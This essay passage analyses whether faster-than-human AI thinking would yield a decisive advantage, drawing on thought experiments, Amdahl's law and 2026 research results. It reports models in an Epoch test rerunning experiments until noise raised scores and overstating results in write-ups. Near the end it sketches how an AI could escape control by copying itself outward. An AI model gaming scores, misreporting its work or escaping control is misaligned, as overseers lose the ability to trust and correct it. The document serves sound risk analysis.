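Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used a lower ratio in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a fast neuron fires about a hundred times. Even if imitating one firing took a thousand transistor operations, a machine could still think roughly 10,000 times faster than a person. This estimates what hardware might allow, not the speed of any existing system.

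Other recent versions assume a much smaller speedup and many more minds. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and four others published in April 2025, hundreds of thousands of AI researchers think about 50 times faster than people, so they do a year's thinking every week. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses that takes ten mental steps for every one that other countries take.

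Speed gives someone a decisive advantage only if four conditions hold. Thinking must be the slow part of the work. The AI must be able to act without waiting for people. Its rivals and the people defending against it must be slower. Poor judgement must not cancel out the gain from speed.

### What a lead is worth at fifty times human speed

An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person would do almost a year's worth of human thinking in a week. The table applies this ratio to some of the delays described earlier.

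| Period | Calendar time | Thinking time at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A weekend, from Friday at 5 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m. | 64 hours | 4 months |
| New York's deadline for reporting an AI incident | 72 hours | 5 months |
| California's deadline | 15 days | 2 years |
| Median time to patch a software flaw that attackers are using | 43 days | 6 years |
| A three-month lead over a rival | 3 months | 12½ years |
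| Average EU law agreed at first reading | 17 months | 71 years |

An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person could do two years' worth of thinking about what to do next before its developer reported an incident, if the developer waited until the last day California allows and nobody had switched the AI off. A laboratory that had such an AI three months before its nearest competitor could put twelve and a half years of thought into its plans in that time.

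Greenblatt and Lifland, whose thought experiment uses the same ratio, already included in it a factor of three for working day and night, so adding a further gain because AI does not sleep would overstate these figures. By their definition, an AI with a ratio of 50 thinks at most about 17 times faster than a person during working hours.

Results also do not improve in proportion to thinking time. A chess player with two years to consider a move would play better than one with two weeks, but not 50 times better. In many situations, people lack a fact that more thought cannot supply, such as whether a rival is bluffing.

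### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Speed would matter most if it helped an AI company build better AI. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), the AI researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland try to estimate this effect by comparing three imaginary companies. All three have the same total computing power, measured in H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

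| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | What a leading company could hire in a rapid expansion | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years of computing | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
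| Years of labour | About 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Chip-years for each year of labour | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp represents how AI researchers would experience one year at an ordinary company with 10 million chips. If they think 50 times faster than humans, the year feels like 50 years to them and each chip seems to run at a fiftieth of its normal speed, so the 10 million chips seem to do the work of 200,000.

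Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, begins with SlowCorp. It has the same computing power as NormalCorp but much less time, fewer people and no outstanding ones, so it should make much less progress in algorithms, the methods that determine how much a company gets from its computing power. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress.

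The move from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp also increases time 50-fold, but it increases staff 50-fold instead of fivefold. Greenblatt concludes that progress should speed up at least tenfold, with a best guess of 20-fold.

Adding staff brings diminishing gains, so Greenblatt made the second increase much larger. If output rises with the number of staff to the power 0.7 in the first step and 0.3 in the second, both increases have about the same effect, since 5 times the staff produces 3.1 times the output (5^0.7) and 50 times the staff produces 3.2 times the output (50^0.3).

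The argument relies on symmetry. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled, but that AutomatedCorp would gain little, must explain why faster research stops being useful at exactly the speed people happen to think. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans but have as many computers. To them, a human laboratory would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. Conversely, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp should expect AutomatedCorp to gain little.

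Even the best guess of 20 is less than half the speed ratio, although AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labour as NormalCorp. The estimate therefore already assumes that much of the extra thinking is wasted or waits for computers.

#### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers learn which methods work by training models, and AutomatedCorp has only one chip-year of computing for each year of labour. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two main obstacles to runaway progress. A fixed supply of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. The report finds that these obstacles would slow progress, but AI could still improve dramatically within months without more chips.

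Greenblatt doubts that computing power is a hard limit. The amount that AI research uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so researchers have already worked with very different ratios of chips to people. One reader replied that the real bottleneck is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models have grown too, so a laboratory cannot run many more such experiments than before. Small experiments are a poor substitute because some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. The reader doubted that any number of experiments on GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could have led to reasoning models.

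Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, which would let it run many experiments near full size. Training that model with a thousandth of the computing power would set the company back a little over four years in algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal rate, it could make up the loss in about two and a half months. This reply assumes the 20-fold rate that the argument is meant to establish, so it shows that the position is consistent but not that it is correct.

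Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, suggests that how much AI could speed up an experiment depends on the experiment's size. Small experiments are limited mostly by the time people spend writing code, which AI can cut. The researchers said large experiments are limited by computing power and running time. AI could help by designing better experiments and removing subtle bugs before a run begins, but a month-long training run would still take a month.

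#### Whether laboratories are fitted to today's mix of inputs

Another reader objected to the comparison with SlowCorp. With 625,000 chips for each researcher and only a week to use them, SlowCorp could not finish a normal training run. Laboratories have spent years adapting their methods to the people and chips they have. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would have learned to train models in a day and to automate far more of its testing. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than in the thought experiment, though the reader could not say by how much.

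AutomatedCorp would have to adapt too, but its researchers would have 50 years to do it. The mismatch therefore makes SlowCorp look worse without holding AutomatedCorp back as much, which weakens the symmetry. Greenblatt discusses a related objection. A wheat farmer who loses nearly all the water loses most of the crop, while one who gets a hundred times more gains little, and researchers and chips might depend on each other in the same way. Greenblatt doubts this makes a big difference, because the amount of computing power used in AI research has already changed so much.

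A third reader thought a tenfold speedup was more likely than a twentyfold one, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might discover the same 20 insights 50 times each.

Nobody has run a laboratory like SlowCorp, so the tenfold gap is a guess, and the estimate for AutomatedCorp is another guess based on that one. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, argue that both sides of this debate rely on weaker data than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to get better data. A laboratory could, for instance, give some teams half the usual computing power and others half the usual time, and compare what they produce.

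### Whether thinking is the slow step

Kevin Kelly called the opposing view "thinkism" in his 2008 essay "Thinkism." He argued that no intelligence could work out how human cells age just by reading and thinking about everything scientists have published. Someone has to run experiments, which can go only as fast as the cells, animals and patients respond. Simulations help only after researchers have compared them with real results.

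Yudkowsky answers that people learn far less from each observation than they could. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. But many other theories would fit three frames equally well. With better reasoning, an AI might need fewer experiments, perhaps far fewer, but it would still need some way to rule theories out.

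Amodei took a position between the two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined AI that worked 10 to 100 times faster than people, and listed what would limit it, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, human rules and the laws of physics. He still expected it to make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in five to ten years, about a tenfold speedup. He also expected AI to find ways around some of these limits over time. For example, clinical trials take years partly because many drugs barely work, and a trial would show sooner that a very effective drug works.

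By Amdahl's law, even a small share of work that cannot speed up greatly reduces what a lead is worth.

| Share of the work that is thinking | Overall speedup at a ratio of 50 | What a three-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 12½ years |
| 99% | 34 | 8 years |
| 95% | 14 | 3½ years |
| 80% | 4.6 | 14 months |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6 months |

Mathematics is close to the top row, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models produced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the company had a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

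Earlier that month OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems, 63% of which were complete solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. But OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and fast thinking produced no result to release on more than nine in ten of them.

People became the slow step as soon as the local smoothing proof was finished. OpenAI asked outside experts how to release it, then published it on 26 October, a week after the Lean version. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks specialists to organize groups to work out what they mean.

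Biology is much further down the table. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which thousands of AI agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents used measurements that scientists had already made and proposed mechanisms for scientists to test. If the analysis would have taken a human team three months and the tests take a year, the agents shorten the project from 15 months to about 12.

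Physical work also becomes harder as a field matures. A physicist who commented on *Superintelligence 5* had done some of the early experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments needed little more than a graphene flake and a few wires. Within a few years, a publishable experiment required stacking several perfectly clean layers and then destroying the surface beneath them. An AI could plan such an experiment in seconds, but someone would still have to stack the layers.

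The evidence therefore supports Kelly's view for medicine, manufacturing and most of physics, and it supports Bostrom's for mathematics and much of software. AI research falls in between because it needs experiments but runs them on computers. An actor seeking power could concentrate on areas where thinking is the slow step, such as hacking, finance and persuasion, though these also depend on other people's responses.

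### Whether the AI has to wait for people

An AI that needs approval at every stage can work only as fast as the person approving. If people's replies take up 80% of a session, as Anthropic reported for its own staff, a model 50 times faster would complete the session only 1.24 times as fast.

How long a fast AI waits for people is partly a choice, though. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), by Anthropic, reports that an internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens, or about 10.5 million words, which would take a person around 18 weeks to read full-time. Close supervision of each step would therefore have made the work many times slower. After the model found the algorithm, Anthropic's researchers spent up to 11 days improving the presentation with Claude before the paper appeared.

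Companies have a reason to remove people from such work. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage. Companies may also become faster without removing everyone. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, argued in reply to a reader who had raised Amdahl's law that faster-moving firms would still emerge even if AI improved only at engineering and never at research.

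METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of the gains from a newer model while people remain involved. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and asked them to make a model-training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because METR counted only active working hours, the result does not show how much sooner a project would finish. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, so the speedup could be quite different elsewhere.

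Outside a laboratory, permission is harder to avoid. To build a factory, an AI would need land, permits, machinery and workers, all of which depend on people who can refuse. It could pay, deceive or persuade them, but it would still have to wait for their answers, as the hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 had to wait for an engineer to attend job interviews. It could get more done by asking thousands of people at once and preparing for every likely reply, but this wouldn't make any one person answer sooner.

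### Whether rivals and defenders are slower

An AI that thinks 50 times faster than people has a smaller speed advantage over a competitor with its own AI. If the rival's system thinks 25 times faster than people, the leader's is only twice as fast as the rival's. During a 15-day reporting period, the rival's AI can do the equivalent of about one year of human thinking to work out a response, while the leader's can do about two.

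In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for some 25 years, and its refutation was one of the month's most surprising results. OpenAI published on 26 October, and Anthropic published a day later. If the two laboratories are this close in ability, neither will stay ahead of the other for long.

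But even a short lead would matter at high speed. If one laboratory had been ten days ahead, thinking 50 times faster would turn that gap into 500 days of thinking, or 1.4 years. Anthropic's discovery came ten days before OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI must have found its proof before announcing it, so these dates do not show who was ahead. Publication dates can also fail to show a large lead, because a company that wanted to keep its advantage would not publish.

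When rivals have equally fast AI, they are better protected from one another than everyone else is from them. Suppose five companies have AI with a ratio of 50. None can easily outpace the other four, but a government whose officials read at human speed is equally far behind all five. The government could use its own AI to follow what was happening, but this would help only if officials could trust the AI's reports and the AI had permission to act on at least some of them.

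Defenders also do not need to think as fast as an attacker if they have set up good defences beforehand. A good lock can protect a bank from a burglar who thinks faster than its guards, and a stock exchange's automatic pause works however clever the traders are. But such defences fail against moves that nobody anticipated, and fast thinking gives an attacker more time to look for those moves.

### Whether judgement keeps up with speed

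The thought experiments usually assume an AI at least as capable as a good human researcher. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models had reached that level. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had developed and neither model had seen.

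Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% before adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original and successful than they were. People then had to check everything, which used up time the models had saved.

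Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, did better. Neither fully matched it, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. But this is one task, and Owen and Bye say the models scored far better than those of a year earlier would have.

Poor judgement matters much more when each attempt takes a lot of time or money. Suppose a person has ten ideas a week and one in ten works, while an AI has 500 a week and only one in a hundred works.

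| How the ideas are tested | Person's successes | AI's successes |
|---|---|---|
| By thought or a quick automatic check | 1 a week | 5 a week |
| By experiment, with room for ten a week | 1 a week | 1 every ten weeks |

If ideas can be checked quickly, the AI can be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still make progress. When experiments are scarce, its extra 490 ideas are useless unless it can tell in advance which ones are promising. This may be why AI solved famous problems in mathematics in the same month that it failed to match one human training method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) also distinguishes tasks whose answers are easy to verify from open-ended ones, but its evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended research comes from only two case studies.

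*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) concludes that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. The models in Epoch's test aimed at the measure in much the same way when they repeated runs to raise their scores, and a faster system could repeat runs more often.

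How long this weakness will last is uncertain. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's ordinary work, such as graphic design and planning research. In an earlier, smaller test, AI had failed every task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that abilities relevant to AI research and development are also becoming harder to measure. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents speed up the company's research but still perform unevenly. If AI became good at judging research, it could quickly generate many plans and pick the best, so its speed would improve its decisions as well as hasten them.

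### If only some of the conditions hold

Losing one condition weakens the argument without removing every danger, and what remains depends on which condition fails.

| Condition that fails | What speed can still give |
|---|---|
| Thinking is the slow step | A large lead in mathematics, software and planning, but a modest one in anything that needs trials or factories |
| The AI can act without people | More work and better preparation, while people can still refuse |
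| Rivals are slower | No lasting lead over rivals with similar AI, though people on all sides have less time to follow events |
| Judgement is good | An advantage where the AI can check its answers, and rapid mistakes elsewhere |

The conditions also need to hold only for the steps of one plan, not for the whole economy. An AI that tried to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would need no factory and perhaps nobody's permission. It would have to be competent at that one task and faster than the people watching it. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot. An AI could therefore escape control even if Kelly is right about medicine and manufacturing.

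An AI that escaped would still need money, equipment and people's cooperation for months or years to overpower governments, and its rivals would be using AI too. Each physical step would give others another chance to notice and respond. A new chip factory, for example, takes years to build and is hard to hide. If thought becomes very fast but construction does not, the slow steps will determine how long others have to react, provided that somebody recognizes what those steps are for.

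The four conditions are connected. An AI with excellent judgement would need fewer experiments, and people would be more willing to let it act alone. A company whose AI met those conditions might also pull ahead of its rivals. A single improvement in judgement could therefore make several of the conditions more likely to hold. If each had a 50% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all four would hold about 6% of the time. Because they are connected, the chance could be much higher.
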